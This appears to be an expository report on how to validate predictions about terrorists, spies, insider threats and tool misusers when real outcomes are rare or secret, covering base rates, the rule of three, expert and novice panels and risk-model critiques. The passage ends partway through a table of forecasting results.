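# How to validate predictions about adversaries and misusers when real outcomes are scarce or secret

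## What is being predicted, and why the outcomes are missing

Validating a predictive model means checking its predictions against what really happened. For models of adversaries and misusers (terrorists, spies, dishonest employees, people who use a software tool to do harm), this direct check is often impossible because the record of real outcomes, called ground truth, does not exist or is inaccessible. Validators then use stand-in outcomes, such as expert ratings, the choices of volunteers who play the attacker, or simulated events. In this report, a "predictor" is any model, score or procedure for predicting what an adversary or misuser will do, or who will become one.

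### Three kinds of predictor

Some predictors assume that an attacker exists and forecast which target or method that attacker will choose. They usually take the form of an attacker-defender game, a mathematical model in which each side takes the action that serves it best, given what the other side may do. *Behavioral validation for a game-theoretic model of attacker strategic decisions* (Kapadia, Unson and colleagues, 2025) examines such a game for soft targets, meaning lightly protected places. The model links the decision to attack to the size of the reward, the chance of getting through several layers of defence, and whether the outer layer appears defended. It predicts, for instance, that attackers will tend to choose undefended targets with a high expected value.

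Other predictors rank people. An employer worried about sabotage or espionage may buy a tool that combines monitoring of computer use with behavioural signs such as disgruntlement to give each employee a risk score. *Methods and Metrics for Evaluating Analytic Insider Threat Tools* (Greitzer and Ferryman, 2013) discusses tools of this kind. Scores for platform users and suspected extremists have the same structure. They are all meant to predict whether a given person will act at all, and nearly everyone will not.

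A third sort of predictor estimates how much a tool would help someone do harm. Suppose a company is about to release an AI chatbot and wants to know whether it would help untrained people with a dangerous task. The company gives 200 novices a harmless task that requires similar skills. One group of 100 has only web search, and the other 100 also have the chatbot. If 10 people in the first group and 16 in the second finish the task, the chatbot's uplift is six percentage points. Forecasting harm from this measure of help requires further assumptions, starting with how many people would try to do harm.

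### Why ground truth is missing

Many of the acts being predicted are rare. When Lathrop and Ezell wrote *Validating terrorism risk assessment models*, nobody had observed a complete terrorist attack with a weapon of mass destruction, by some definitions of the term. Espionage is only slightly more common. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review of lie-detector evidence for the US government, put the FBI's record at one major spy caught among perhaps 100,000 agents in the bureau's history. With so few cases, the people building a model and the people testing it need the same ones. According to Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?*, the US National Security Agency tested its Skynet project, which searched phone records for terrorists, on seven known terrorists and a random sample of 100,000 phone users. The agency gave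 the algorithm six of the terrorists and tested whether it could find the seventh among the phone users. Patrick Ball of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group objected that there were too few known terrorists to train and test on, and that any test on the training records would be worthless. Holding back the seventh terrorist answers the second objection for that case, but doesn't address the shortage of known terrorists.

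Preventing an attack removes the outcome that would have tested the prediction. If police arrest a man because his score was high, nobody can observe whether he would have attacked. Better predictions and faster responses therefore leave less evidence. Some researchers have used the interruption itself as the outcome. In *Reliability and Validity of Risk Assessment Tools for Violent Extremism*, a systematic review of 20 studies, Brouillette-Alarie, Hassan and colleagues (2025) list "whether an attack was stopped or not" among the convenience measures they found. Whether an attack is stopped depends on police work and luck as well as on the person assessed.

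Undetected acts cause a different problem, because the record exists but is wrong. Personnel files list an uncaught spy as a loyal employee, so a validator counts flagging her as a false alarm and clearing her as a success. Suppose an agency has 20 spies and has caught five, and a predictor flags 16 of the 20, including four of the five. The files show four hits and one miss, which gives the correct detection rate of 80%, but they also count the other 12 flagged spies as false alarms. Even the detection rate is reliable only if the caught spies resemble the uncaught ones, and they may not if investigators look mainly at people already under suspicion (the problem of selective labels).

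Adversaries also adapt to the predictor. Greitzer and Ferryman describe insiders who keep their activity below an alarm threshold and gradually accustom the system to increasingly strange behaviour. The National Research Council had the same worry about the polygraph, because the serious security threats it is meant to catch are also the people with the most reason to learn how to defeat it.

Even a large record of attacks can lack the outcomes a defender needs. *Learning Adversary Behavior in Security Games* (2015) examines why, in earlier research, models learned from past attacks predicted well, yet the defence plans computed from them could do badly in practice. A record of many attacks against a few patrol patterns shows how attackers respond to those patterns, but the defender uses the model to choose a new pattern, about which the record holds little. For the model to be useful in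 making that choice, the data must contain attackers' responses to a variety of defences. New tactics raise a similar problem, because historical data leave out threats nobody has yet seen. The homeland-security project in *Validating risk models*, from CAOE, a research centre at Arizona State University, starts from this point.

Finally, the outcome may exist where the validator cannot see it. Greitzer and Ferryman had a collection of emails from 167 senders, about 5.25 million words, and knew that some of the senders had lost their jobs, but not what any of them had done. The National Research Council asked federal agencies for classified research on ways of beating the polygraph and requested a classified briefing, but it found no such research and could not tell whether any existed. The agencies that screened staff by polygraph also did not collect their data in a form that would show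 how accurate the screening was.

The remedy depends on which of these causes is at work. Waiting longer helps when the events are rare, but not when they were prevented. A security clearance gives access to secret files, but those files don't identify spies who were never detected.

### Accuracy when almost everyone is harmless

Four measures describe how well a predictor sorts people. The base rate is the share of a population that really commits the act in a given period. Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the predictor flags, and specificity the share of harmless cases that it leaves alone. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real. Sensitivity and specificity each concern one group, the guilty or the harmless. Precision mixes the two groups, and so it depends on their sizes:

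precision = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

Take 1,000,000 people, of whom 10 will attack, and a test with 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity. The expected numbers are as follows.

| | Will attack | Will not attack | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9.9 | 9,999.9 | 10,009.8 |
| Not flagged | 0.1 | 989,990.1 | 989,990.2 |
| Total | 10 | 999,990 | 1,000,000 |

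The test flags about 10,000 people, and about 10 of them are true positives, so its precision is 0.1%. Nearly all the flags come from wrongly flagging 1% of a very large harmless group, so a better detection rate hardly helps. Schneier (2007), in *How to Not Catch Terrorists*, assumed a system for spotting terrorist plots that missed only one in 1,000 and still concluded that false alarms would make it useless. In the example above, that improvement would catch only about 0.1 more people on average. For half the flags to be correct, the test would need a specificity of about 99.999%. Overall accuracy is also misleading, because a rule that flags nobody is right about 99.999% of the time, which is more often than the test.

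"Useless" is a little too strong, because a flag raises the chance that a person is an attacker a hundredfold, from 0.001% to 0.1%. Whether that is useful depends on what happens after a flag. Schneier points out that a false alarm about credit-card fraud leads to only one phone call. Suppose a flag led only to a low-effort second check. If that check were equally accurate and made its errors independently, about 110 people would remain flagged, roughly 10 of them real attackers. But two tests that draw on the same behaviour are unlikely to make independent errors. The National Research Council thought combined screening of this kind might help, but found no serious investigation of it.

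The Council's figures show how much the meaning of a failed test depends on how common guilt is among the people tested. It considered a polygraph procedure with a fixed accuracy, set to catch half of all deceptive people. Among criminal suspects with a 50% chance of guilt, 81% of those who fail would be guilty, compared with 0.4% among employees with a base rate of one in 1,000. Changing the threshold would reduce missed violators only by increasing false accusations, or the reverse. Even a test more accurate than the Council thought the polygraph could be in the field would fail about 1,600 innocent employees in a workforce of 10,000 if it were set to catch 16 of the 20 serious violators.

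The precision reported in a validation study can be misleading. Researchers who cannot wait for attacks often assemble known attackers and compare them with people who did not attack. In a sample of 50 attackers and 50 non-attackers, the 99% test would have a precision of 99%. In the population of a million, its precision is 0.1%, because attackers are much rarer there. An assembled sample can help estimate sensitivity and specificity if its members resemble the people the predictor will be used on, but the precision measured in it does not carry over to that population.

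A random sample of 10,000 people from that million, by contrast, would contain 0.1 attackers on average, so the study would probably include none and be unable to measure sensitivity.

### What a run of no events can establish

A sample without attacks can still be used to estimate an upper limit on their probability, using the rule of three. Suppose each trial (a person watched for a year, say) has the same small chance *p* of producing an attack. The chance of seeing none in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The upper 95% limit on *p* is the value at which this chance is 5%. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. Because ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small, the limit is about 3/*n*.

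So if nobody in a sample of 10,000 attacks within the year, the true rate could still be as high as three in 10,000, thirty times the example's rate of 10 per million. Lowering that limit to 10 per million would take a sample of 300,000 people with no attacks. The rule also applies to a predictor's misses. A predictor that caught all of 50 known attackers might still miss up to about 6% of attackers like them. The rule is too rough for very small samples, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, reserves it for samples above 30. The exact formula still works for smaller ones. If Skynet had found each of its seven terrorists in turn, its true miss rate could still have been as high as about 35%.

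All this assumes that someone would have noticed the event. The medical guide tells reviewers who meet a claim of "no serious adverse effects" to ask how thoroughly anyone looked. *Missing data as data* notes that no reported burglaries from 99% of a population is better evidence than none from 10%, provided that people report truthfully, which spies do not. If the authorities detect only half of all events, the limit doubles to 6/*n*, and if nobody knows the detection rate, nobody can compute a limit. The rule also fails when attackers adapt, because the trials are no longer alike once the attacker has studied the defence.

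### The diagnosis of 2016 and the reviews since

Understanding the state of the field requires distinguishing two kinds of validity. Criterion validity is agreement between a prediction and the real outcome. Convergent validity is agreement between two independent measures of the same thing, neither of which is known to be right. Two independent risk scores that agree have convergent validity, but both may be wrong about who attacks.

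In 2016 the journal *Risk Analysis* ran a special issue on validating models of adversary behaviour. In *Introductions to Adversary Behavior*, a three-page editorial, the issue's editors Zhuang, Bier and Guikema (2016) wrote that few if any such models had been validated, and attributed this to sparse empirical data. This was the judgement of well-placed specialists rather than a count. They added that some organisations require validation before they will use a model. *Validating Models of Adversary Behavior*, an account of the associated research project from CREATE, a centre at the University of Southern California, also records a consensus that validation was challenging and "often not feasible" because public data on rare events was lacking.

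Later reviews of attacker-defender games give little reason to revise the verdict, though they do not test it directly. *A review of attacker-defender games* (2024) covers 127 articles from 15 years, most of which assume a perfectly rational attacker and complete information. Collins, Xu and Brown (2024), in *Game-Theoretic Cybersecurity*, examined 80 papers but excluded validation against real-world measurements because, they said, measuring the models' parameters is itself an open problem. The survey *Information Security Games* (2021) notes that many models rely on proofs under their own assumptions and calls for tests with real or simulated attackers.

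Individual studies have gone further than the reviews. *Learning Adversary Behavior in Security Games* includes experiments on real poaching data from Uganda, where poachers strike often enough to leave a record. Kapadia and colleagues asked 454 US adults to decide whether to attack in 24 scenarios, and found that their choices were generally consistent with the game's predictions. They call the model validated, but they checked it against a stand-in outcome, the choices of recruits from an online panel, so its criterion validity for real attackers remains unknown.

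The evidence on risk scores is more direct, because Brouillette-Alarie and colleagues searched for validation studies. Their search, which ran to the end of 2021, found 20 studies of six tools for assessing violent extremism. Raters using the same tool agreed well in research settings, with kappas between 0.76 and 0.93 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement), but in one of the two field studies the values ranged from 0.47 to 0.80. The only study that examined convergent validity found a lack of convergence. The most favorable result was for the TRAP-18, a checklist for terrorist threat assessment, whose scores had a pooled correlation of 0.62 with outcomes. However, all the studies in that pool used cases whose outcome was already known, and their results varied widely. None of the 20 studies assessed people first and then waited to see who turned violent. On this evidence, the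 2016 diagnosis of models of attackers' choices also applies to scores for individual extremists, at least up to the end of 2021.

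## Stating the claim and choosing a substitute for real outcomes

Before looking at any results, a validator should write down the decision the predictor serves, the exact claim, the population the claim covers, and the result that would count as failure. Without this record, the validator can present almost any result as a success, because a predictor that does badly at one task may do acceptably at another. The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) lists good modelling practices, the first of which is to define clearly the model's purpose and the decisions it supports.

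### The claim and the failure rule

The claim may be a ranking (attack A is likelier than attack B), a probability (the chance of attack A this year is 2%), a flag (this person is a threat) or the effect of a countermeasure (guarding one entrance will prevent more attacks than it diverts to the other). Each type of claim needs different evidence. Evidence for a ranking doesn't have to show that the probabilities behind it are accurate, because the order can be right even if every probability is ten times too high. A claim about a countermeasure needs evidence about how attackers will respond to a defence they have not yet faced, which a model can get wrong even if it describes past attacks perfectly.

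The US government compared the risks of 28 biological agents in its 2006 bioterrorism assessment, but it reported only relative risks and did not disclose the constant it had used to scale them. A National Research Council committee objected in 2008 that people who manage risks need to know roughly how large the probabilities and consequences are. Relative risks can at best support the claim that one agent deserves more attention than another, so they cannot help a government divide money between bioterrorism and influenza. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation similarly complained that the assessment did not indicate how worried to be about bioterrorism compared with other threats.

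A predictor that is too weak to identify individual culprits can still be good enough to rank defences. Suppose an employer has 100,000 staff, 50 of whom are stealing secrets, and a risk score with 60% sensitivity and 95% specificity. (This base rate, 0.05%, is the higher of two that Greitzer and Ferryman use in their calculations.) The score flags 30 of the 50 thieves and about 5,000 innocent people, so its precision is 0.6%, and more than 99% of accusations based on a flag would be wrong. The score can still help the employer decide where to apply a mild control, such as requiring a colleague's approval for large file transfers. If the employer can apply the control to only about 5,000 people, choosing the flagged staff covers 30 thieves, while choosing the same number of staff at random covers two or three. Even if the true sensitivity were only 30%, the flagged group would include 15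 thieves, so the employer doesn't need an exact figure to choose between these options.

For the mild control, the rule might be that the score fails if fewer than three of the next ten thieves caught without its help are among the 5% of staff it flagged. A useless score would pass by luck about 1% of the time, and a score with 60% sensitivity would fail about 1% of the time. Because of selective labels, the test is worthless if investigators used the score to decide whom to look at. For accusations, the employer might require at least half the flags to be correct. On the assumed figures, arithmetic is enough to show that the score fails that rule, without a study.

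The population also determines how large a study must be, because a small sample may contain no cases. Greitzer and Ferryman advise sampling at least 50,000 people in an organisation of 100,000 with a base rate of 0.01%.

A failure rule should also name a simple baseline that the predictor has to beat. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, quote an evaluation of a US defence project for forecasting international crises, which had targets of 80% accuracy and 70% precision. The evaluator found that naive models based mainly on whether a country had been in crisis before could come close to both targets. For example, suppose 20 of 100 countries were in conflict last year, and this year four of those conflicts ended and four began elsewhere. The forecast "same as last year" has 92% accuracy and 80% precision, but it misses every new conflict.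 If the forecast is used to decide when to send a warning, the failure rule has to count new conflicts separately.

### Judging a model by its advice

Nobody can apply rules like these to an event that has never happened. JASON, a panel of scientists that advises the US Defense Department, therefore concluded that nobody can validate predictive models of such events and that "unvalidated models cannot be relied upon" (Aftergood 2009, *JASON Cautions on Predicting Terrorist Events*). The panel allowed that analysts might assume rare events correlate with more frequent ones, which they can model reliably.

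Lathrop and Ezell (2016), in *Validation in the Absence of Observed Events*, argue that decision makers want validation because they want to know whether a model will advise them well. They therefore redefine validation as a test of how well a model can advise decisions about managing terrorism risk. The test must rest on cues available in the observable world and focus on risk management, meaning what people can do to affect that world.

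Lathrop and Ezell derive four questions from their experience with nine models of terrorism with weapons of mass destruction: whether the model captures how an attack begins, whether it captures the sequence of events by which the attack unfolds, whether it considers scenarios that nobody has anticipated, and whether it considers alternative causal chains. They also describe three common faults in the use of data: bias in experts' confidence, failure to cross-reference experts, and problematic estimates of how often terrorists start an attack. Cabayan, Ehlschlaeger and colleagues had already tied validity to use in *Humans in the Loop* (2013), a white paper on social science for the US military, where they held that a validated theory has to be relevant to the people who conduct operations.

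A model can pass without predicting anything correctly, because the four questions concern only what the model includes. Two models could each include all four elements, while one puts the chance of attack A at 90% and the other at 10%. Both would pass, but they might recommend opposite defences.

In their later chapter, which draws on 11 models, Lathrop and Ezell reply that analysts compared models with observed events only to find out how well the models could advise decision makers. That seems right, and the employer's score is a case in which rough predictions give sound advice. However, comparison with events served that purpose well because it could expose a wrong model whatever its builders believed. A list of questions about the model's contents can't do that, so the proposal still needs some way to detect bad advice.

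### The critics of terrorism risk models

Critics of terrorism risk models also care about the quality of the advice, which they think can be bad. The 2008 National Research Council committee found mathematical mistakes in the bioterrorism assessment, but its more basic complaint was that experts had supplied the probabilities of terrorists' decisions as inputs, as they might for storms. Unlike storms, terrorists observe defences and adjust to them. The committee concluded that the analysis should produce these probabilities as outputs, and that nobody should base decisions on the assessment until it was corrected.

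Two years later the National Research Council reviewed six of the department's risk models and processes. It judged only the natural hazards analysis adequate for supporting decisions, because the validity and reliability of the rest were untested. Flood and earthquake modellers can compare earlier predictions with what happened. The committee had heard of no validation studies for the terrorism models, and secrecy was apparently not the reason. It also said that asking experts whether a model's results look odd is not an adequate check.

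*How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) shows how a model can recommend the worse defence even if its probabilities are correct. In its example, an attacker can attempt plan A, with a 30% chance of success, or plan B, with a 60% chance. A successful attack kills a million people if the defender has not protected against that plan. The defender can reduce the deaths to 100,000 for one plan, or to 200,000 for both. A conventional analysis predicts that the attacker will choose plan B and recommends defending against B alone.

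But suppose the attacker can first find out whether B would work, and switches to A if it would not. The chance of a successful attack is then 60% with B and 12% (40% × 30%) with A. Defending against B alone saves 540,000 lives on average, and splitting the defence saves 576,000. Brown and Cox also describe an attacker who can learn nothing decisive, and one who can learn whether each plan would work and prefers A if both would. Extending their arithmetic to those cases gives the following expected numbers of lives saved.

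| What the attacker can learn in advance | Defend against B alone | Split the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing decisive | 540,000 | 480,000 |
| Whether B would work | 540,000 | 576,000 |
| Whether each plan would work | 378,000 | 576,000 |

So the conventional advice is right in the first case and wrong in the other two. Lathrop and Ezell's proposal lacks a rule for when a model fails, and calculations like these could supply one. The validator calculates how well a model's recommended defence would perform under several assumptions about the attacker, and rejects the model if its advice falls too far short of the best affordable alternative. Here, defending against B alone falls short by up to 198,000 lives, and splitting the defence falls short by up to 60,000. The calculation can expose fragile advice, but it can't establish which row of the table is true.

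Records of real attacks can mislead in a similar way. Brown and Cox imagine a history in which 46% of A attacks and 11% of B attacks succeeded. A defender who does not know that some attackers are elite and others ordinary might respond by strengthening the defence against A. Elite attackers succeeded in 50% of their A attacks and 91% of their few B attacks, while ordinary attackers succeeded in 5% and 10%. B works about twice as well for both groups, and looks less dangerous only because elite attackers mostly chose A. If a stronger defence against A pushes attackers towards B, they will succeed about twice as often.

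Ezell, who led the writing of the article that Brown and Cox criticized, replied that intelligence analysts do consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples don't show that the critics' own methods would work at full scale. Brown and Cox answered that analysts cannot consider knowledge they lack, and that one counterexample refutes a general claim. I think Brown and Cox are right about the logic. But their examples are hypothetical, so they show that such errors are possible, not how often they occur in real models.

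### Combining several models of the adversary

If nobody can confirm a single model of the attacker, a validator can at least check how much the predictions depend on which model is used. *Using plural modeling for predicting decisions made by adaptive adversaries* (Buede, Mahoney and colleagues, 2012) proposes running several models and aggregating their predictions. The models differ in their assumptions about who the adversary is, what he knows about the defences, what he wants, what would trigger an attack and how he makes decisions.

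Suppose three models estimate the chance that an attacker will choose a certain target. The model that assumes he is calculating gives 70%, the one that assumes he imitates others gives 20%, and the one that assumes he takes the easiest option gives 40%. With weights of 50%, 30% and 20%, the combined estimate is 49%. The weights are judgements, since there are too few attacks to estimate them from, so the spread from 20% to 70% is at least as informative as the average. If one defence does best under all three models, the defender can adopt it without knowing which model is right. This agreement is weaker evidence if the models share an assumption, such as that the attacker cannot do research, because they may all be wrong for the same reason.

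### The available substitutes

Greitzer and Ferryman describe three strategies for evaluating tools that detect insider threats. The first is to compare a tool's scores with expert judgements, which they did with ten experts. The second is to plant known cases in ordinary data (an injection test), which they did with a collection of emails. The third is to test the tool against known outcomes, which they consider the most rigorous strategy when the data exist.

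For a ranking claim, they suggest showing experts a list that mixes the highest scorers with people chosen at random. In their example, the experts consider 24 of the 50 high scorers worth attention, but only one of the 50 others. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an "enrichment ratio" of 24, which they interpret as the saving in investigators' time. The ratio is fragile, because one more person of interest in the random group would halve it. It also measures whom experts consider worth attention, and experts may be wrong about who is dangerous.

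Records of known outcomes also have gaps. In *Studying Terrorism Empirically*, Safer-Lichtenstein, LaFree and Loughran (2017) used a database of political extremists in the United States and found that estimates of basic probabilities could vary dramatically with how much data was missing and how researchers handled it. For example, if 30 of 100 recorded extremists had a criminal record, 30 did not and the information was missing for 40, the true share with a record could be anywhere from 30% to 70%.

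Validators now use several substitutes beyond these three strategies. The table lists them all with rough relative costs, which can vary a great deal within a row. For example, a role-player may be someone answering an online questionnaire or a member of a red team, a group that plays the attacker in an exercise. The National Academies' 2008 bioterrorism review warned that red-team exercises can become large and complex.

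| Substitute | What it can show | What it cannot show | Typical cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known past cases | Whether the predictor separates recorded offenders from other people | How it does on undetected offenders or new tactics | Low if the files are open, high if someone must compile them |
| Expert judgement | Whether the predictor agrees with specialists | Whether the specialists are right | Low to moderate |
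| Novice judgement | Whether specialists' answers differ from those of untrained people | Which group is closer to real adversaries | Low |
| Role-players | How people choose when given an attacker's goals and information | Whether real attackers choose the same way | Low online, high for a staffed exercise |
| Comparable groups that can be observed | Whether the method predicts real choices somewhere | Whether it works equally well on the intended population | Moderate |
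| Injection test | Whether the predictor finds cases like the planted ones | Whether real cases resemble them, or how common they are | Low to moderate |
| Simulation | Whether the predictor works if the simulator's assumptions hold | Whether they hold | Moderate to build, low to repeat |
| Sealed test set | How the predictor does on outcomes its builders have not seen | How it does on outcomes nobody recorded | High, since it needs a trusted holder |
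| Human uplift study | How much an AI system improves participants' performance on a safe task | How many people would misuse the system | High |

The written claim narrows the choice of substitute. An employer who wants to accuse individuals needs real outcomes, from past cases or a sealed test set, and expert agreement cannot replace them. A claim about a countermeasure requires evidence of how people respond to different defences, which role-players or an observable group can supply. Weaker evidence may be enough to rank defences, particularly if it comes from two substitutes with different faults. Role-players lack an attacker's motives and past cases don't include new tactics, so a ranking that holds in both tests is better supported than one that two expert panels approved after reading the same case files.

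## Comparing the predictor with expert and novice judgement

Agreement with specialists gives a predictor only convergent validity, but the comparison takes few resources and can show that a predictor ignores evidence specialists think is important. The cases need careful selection, because almost any predictor will agree with almost any panel on easy ones.

### The procedure in order

The validator first writes scenarios, each describing one person or situation. A scenario should contain only the evidence that the predictor sees. If the experts read a paragraph about a man's grudge and the predictor receives only the word "disgruntled", the experts and the predictor may disagree because of the missing details. Most scenarios should be hard to judge, since everybody can tell an exemplary employee from an open saboteur.

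Next, experts who did not help to build the predictor rate the scenarios without seeing its output. Each expert works alone and gets the scenarios in a different order. In *Modelling Cyber-Security Experts' Decision Making Processes using Aggregation Operators*, Miller, Wagner and colleagues (2016) had their raters work silently at separate desks so that they could not influence each other.

The validator then measures how well the raters agree with one another, since no predictor can match a panel that has no common view. Next, the validator compares the panel's ratings with a simple baseline, such as a count of warning signs, and with novices' ratings of the same scenarios. The validator scores the predictor last, using a failure rule written beforehand. The rule might be that the predictor fails unless its R² (the share of the variation in the panel's ratings that its output accounts for)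 exceeds the baseline's by at least 0.1.

Even with better scenarios, an expert panel is better at recognising false alarms than at finding the people the system missed. Greitzer and Ferryman point out that experts cannot read everything a monitoring system collects about every employee over months or years. They can check the people the system flagged, or judge short summaries. Experts may also notice a threat that the system does not model, and then it is unclear how to score the disagreement.

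### Ten experts and 24 employees

Greitzer, Noonan and colleagues (2010), in *Identifying at-Risk Employees*, followed most of these steps at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, which is run for the US government. Their predictor was a Bayesian network, a model that combines evidence using the rules of probability. It calculated a risk score from the presence or absence of twelve warning signs, such as disgruntlement, disregard for authority and absenteeism.

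Two human-resources experts told the researchers how common each sign was and how alarming it would be on its own. Their first estimates of how common the signs were seemed too high, so the researchers asked how many people in a workforce of about 4,000 would show each sign in a year. They thought the new answers were better but did not report checking them against personnel records. The twelve signs can occur in 4,096 combinations, too many to rate, so the two experts rated 110 of them and an algorithm estimated the ratings for the rest.

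As a first check, the researchers compared the network's output with the same two experts' ratings of 61 cases and got an R² of 0.92. This mostly shows that the network reproduced the information those experts had supplied.

For the main study, ten other members of staff, nine from human resources and one line manager, each judged 24 scenarios. They sorted them into up to ten piles, from "no concern" to "highest concern", and then ranked the scenarios within each pile. Everyone had to use the first and last piles, so even a rater who thought all 24 employees harmless had to put somebody in the "highest concern" pile. The scores can therefore support claims about how the employees rank, but not about how dangerous any of them is.

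The researchers tested three other models on the same ratings.

| Model | How it combines the warning signs | R² against the experts' scores |
|---|---|---|
| Counting | Adds them up | 0.25 |
| Linear regression | Adds them up with a separate weight for each | 0.59 |
| Bayesian network | Estimates a probability for each combination | 0.60 |
| Neural network | Weights them and allows some interaction | 0.61 |

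Greitzer and Ferryman's later account puts the counting model at 0.26. The experts clearly cared more about some signs than others, and counting loses that information. Once a model weights the signs, however, the network's extra complexity adds almost nothing. A validator who compared the network only with counting might have credited its probabilities with an improvement that a weighted sum also achieves. Greitzer and colleagues preferred the network for other reasons, mainly that it can handle missing information and its scores are easier to explain than a neural network's.

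### Kendall's W and the agreement ceiling

The ten experts did not agree perfectly with one another, which matters when judging whether an R² of 0.60 is mediocre. For a scenario about an employee who was withdrawn and under stress, two experts gave scores of 1 and 2 and two others gave 73 and 74, on a scale running from 1 to the mid-90s, so no single prediction could be close to all four.

Kendall's W measures agreement among several people who rank the same cases. For *m* raters and *n* cases, add up the ranks that each case receives. If *S* is the sum of the squared differences between these totals and their mean, then

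W = 12*S* / (*m*²(*n*³ − *n*))

*W* is 1 if all the raters rank the cases in the same order. With ten raters and 24 cases, the largest possible *S* is 115,000. The study's *W* of 0.707 corresponds to an *S* of about 81,300.

W flatters a small panel, because ten unrelated rankings would still give a W of about 0.1. The mean rank correlation between pairs of raters does not have this problem, and it follows directly from W:

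mean correlation = (*m*W − 1) / (*m* − 1) = (10 × 0.707 − 1) / 9 = 0.67

This correlation limits how well the predictor can match individual experts' ratings. Suppose each expert's ratings combine a view shared by the whole panel with personal deviations that are independent of each other. The correlation between two experts, here 0.67, is then the share of the variation that comes from the shared view. A perfect model of the shared view would explain only that share, so its R² against individual ratings would be about 0.67.

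The ceiling is approximate because W uses ranks while the study's R² uses scores, and because the deviations may not be independent, for example if a few of the experts once worked for the same employer. Other measures give similar results. The study's two measures of agreement on scores are 0.68 and 0.65, and the average score for each case accounts for 68% of all the variation in the study's published ratings.

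The Bayesian network captured about nine-tenths of the variance this ceiling allows, and counting captured less than four-tenths. A failure rule that required an R² of 0.8 would have rejected even a perfect model of the panel's view. The ceiling rises to about 0.95 when the validator predicts the panel's average scores, because averaging ten experts cancels most of their personal deviations. The same model therefore looks much better against averages than against single ratings, and a reported R² is hard to interpret unless the researchers specify which they used.

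### What the study can show

The two experts who supplied the weights were not among the ten raters, whom the full report calls "another set of experts". But all twelve worked at the same laboratory, and its human-resources management recommended the ten raters, so the two groups may share habits of judgement that people elsewhere do not.

The network that produced the 0.60 also differed from the one the two experts had helped to build. Greitzer and Ferryman describe a model fitted to those two experts' judgements. According to the full report, the researchers retrained the network ten times, each time using nine raters' scores to predict the scores of the tenth. This held back a rater, but the nine had already scored the same 24 cases. A lookup table that ignored the warning signs and stored the nine raters' average for each case would do slightly better than the network. Given the mean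 correlation of 0.67 between raters, its expected R² is about 0.64. So the study shows that twelve warning signs are enough to reproduce the panel's opinion of these 24 employees. The researchers would have had to hold back cases as well as raters to find out whether the network would rate a 25th employee as the experts would.

The study's printed list of scenarios appears to contain an error, which matters for anyone reanalysing the data. Cases 2 and 13 are listed with the same warning signs, disgruntlement and disregard for authority, but their mean scores are 65.8 and 16.9. All ten experts scored case 13 lower, so a misprint is much more likely than inconsistent scoring.

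None of this tests criterion validity, and the researchers say they make no judgement about whether the experts' opinions are accurate. To test it, they propose recording the warning signs and what people did for several years, without acting on the signs, and then comparing the two. Such a study would need a large workforce, because if 0.05% of staff steal secrets, as in the earlier employer example, a workforce of 4,000 contains only two thieves.

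### Later panels

Greitzer, Purl and colleagues repeated the exercise with a wider panel and many more warning signs (*Modeling Expert Judgments of Insider Threat Using Ontology Structure*, 2019). Thirteen experts from at least five organisations rated how concerning each of 202 signs would be by itself. Seven of them then ranked 45 cases each, with two to five signs per case.

Counting the signs gave an R² of 0.26, almost the same as in 2010. Adding up each sign's rating gave 0.48. A model that weighted each of 29 categories of sign reached 0.54, and a regression that fitted a separate weight for every sign reached 0.76, which the researchers treat as an upper limit.

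The 0.76 probably overstates what anyone could achieve on new cases. The seven experts produced 315 rankings. If the regression fitted a separate weight to each of the 202 signs, its expected R² would be about 0.64 even on random rankings, because so many weights can fit noise. By the same calculation, 29 weights would yield about 0.09, and the sum of ratings almost nothing. The 0.48 is therefore the result least inflated by fitting noise. It shows that experts' opinions of combinations of signs follow fairly well from their opinions of the individual signs, though the seven who ranked the cases had also helped to supply the ratings. The researchers call expert judgements a proxy for testing the signs in a real workplace.

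Miller and colleagues studied how experts judge the difficulty of attacks on a computer system. GCHQ, the UK's signals intelligence agency, selected 39 specialists, who ranked ten hypothetical attacks by difficulty and separately rated the 26 security components involved. The researchers searched for a formula that would predict each specialist's ranking of the attacks from that specialist's component ratings. They fitted it to half of the specialists and tested it on the other half, where its predicted rankings correlated at above 0.5 with the specialists' own. Unlike in the laboratory's lookup problem, the formula was tested on new ratings from each new person, although the ten attacks were the same.

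Miller and colleagues' informal null hypothesis is that security experts are not really expert, in which case no formula would link their ratings of the components to their rankings of the attacks. But such a link shows only that the experts' judgements were consistent, and an amateur with mistaken ideas about firewalls could be just as consistent.

### What a novice group adds

Novices' judgements can help check the expert benchmark. Suppose students with no experience of personnel work had sorted the laboratory's 24 cases. They could easily have guessed that a disgruntled, angry employee who ignores the rules should rank above one who is often absent, especially as the researchers gave every participant a table explaining the warning signs. If the students had ranked the cases in the same order as the professionals, the expert benchmark may have reflected no special knowledge, and a predictor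 that matched it would have matched common sense.

Novices usually agree with each other less than experts do, so a direct comparison can make the groups seem more different than they are. Suppose pairs of experts correlate at 0.67 and pairs of novices at 0.50. If both groups hold the same underlying view, an expert and a novice should correlate at about √(0.67 × 0.50) = 0.58. A result close to 0.58 would mean that the experts' shared view is nearly the same as the novices'. If the result were 0.30, the groups would be judging by different things, and the validator would still have to find out which group was closer to the truth.

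That last step needs known outcomes, which Green and Armstrong (2004) had in *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts*. They wrote descriptions of eight real conflicts that were either obscure or disguised. One was a 1970s border dispute between Iraq and Syria, according to *Don’t Trust Experts’ Forecasts, O.R. Study Says*, a summary from INFORMS, which published the final paper. Participants predicted what the parties would decide by choosing from three to six options. The experts were specialists in conflict management, forecasting or the subject of the dispute, and the novices were university students.

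| Conflict | Chance | Novices correct | Experts correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artists' protest | 17% | 5% | 10% |
| Distribution arrangement | 33% | 5% | 38% |
| Telecoms takeover | 25% | 10% | 0% |
| Pay plan | 25% | 27% | 18% |
| Investment proposal | 33% | 29% | 36% |
| Personal grievance | 25% | 44% | 31% |
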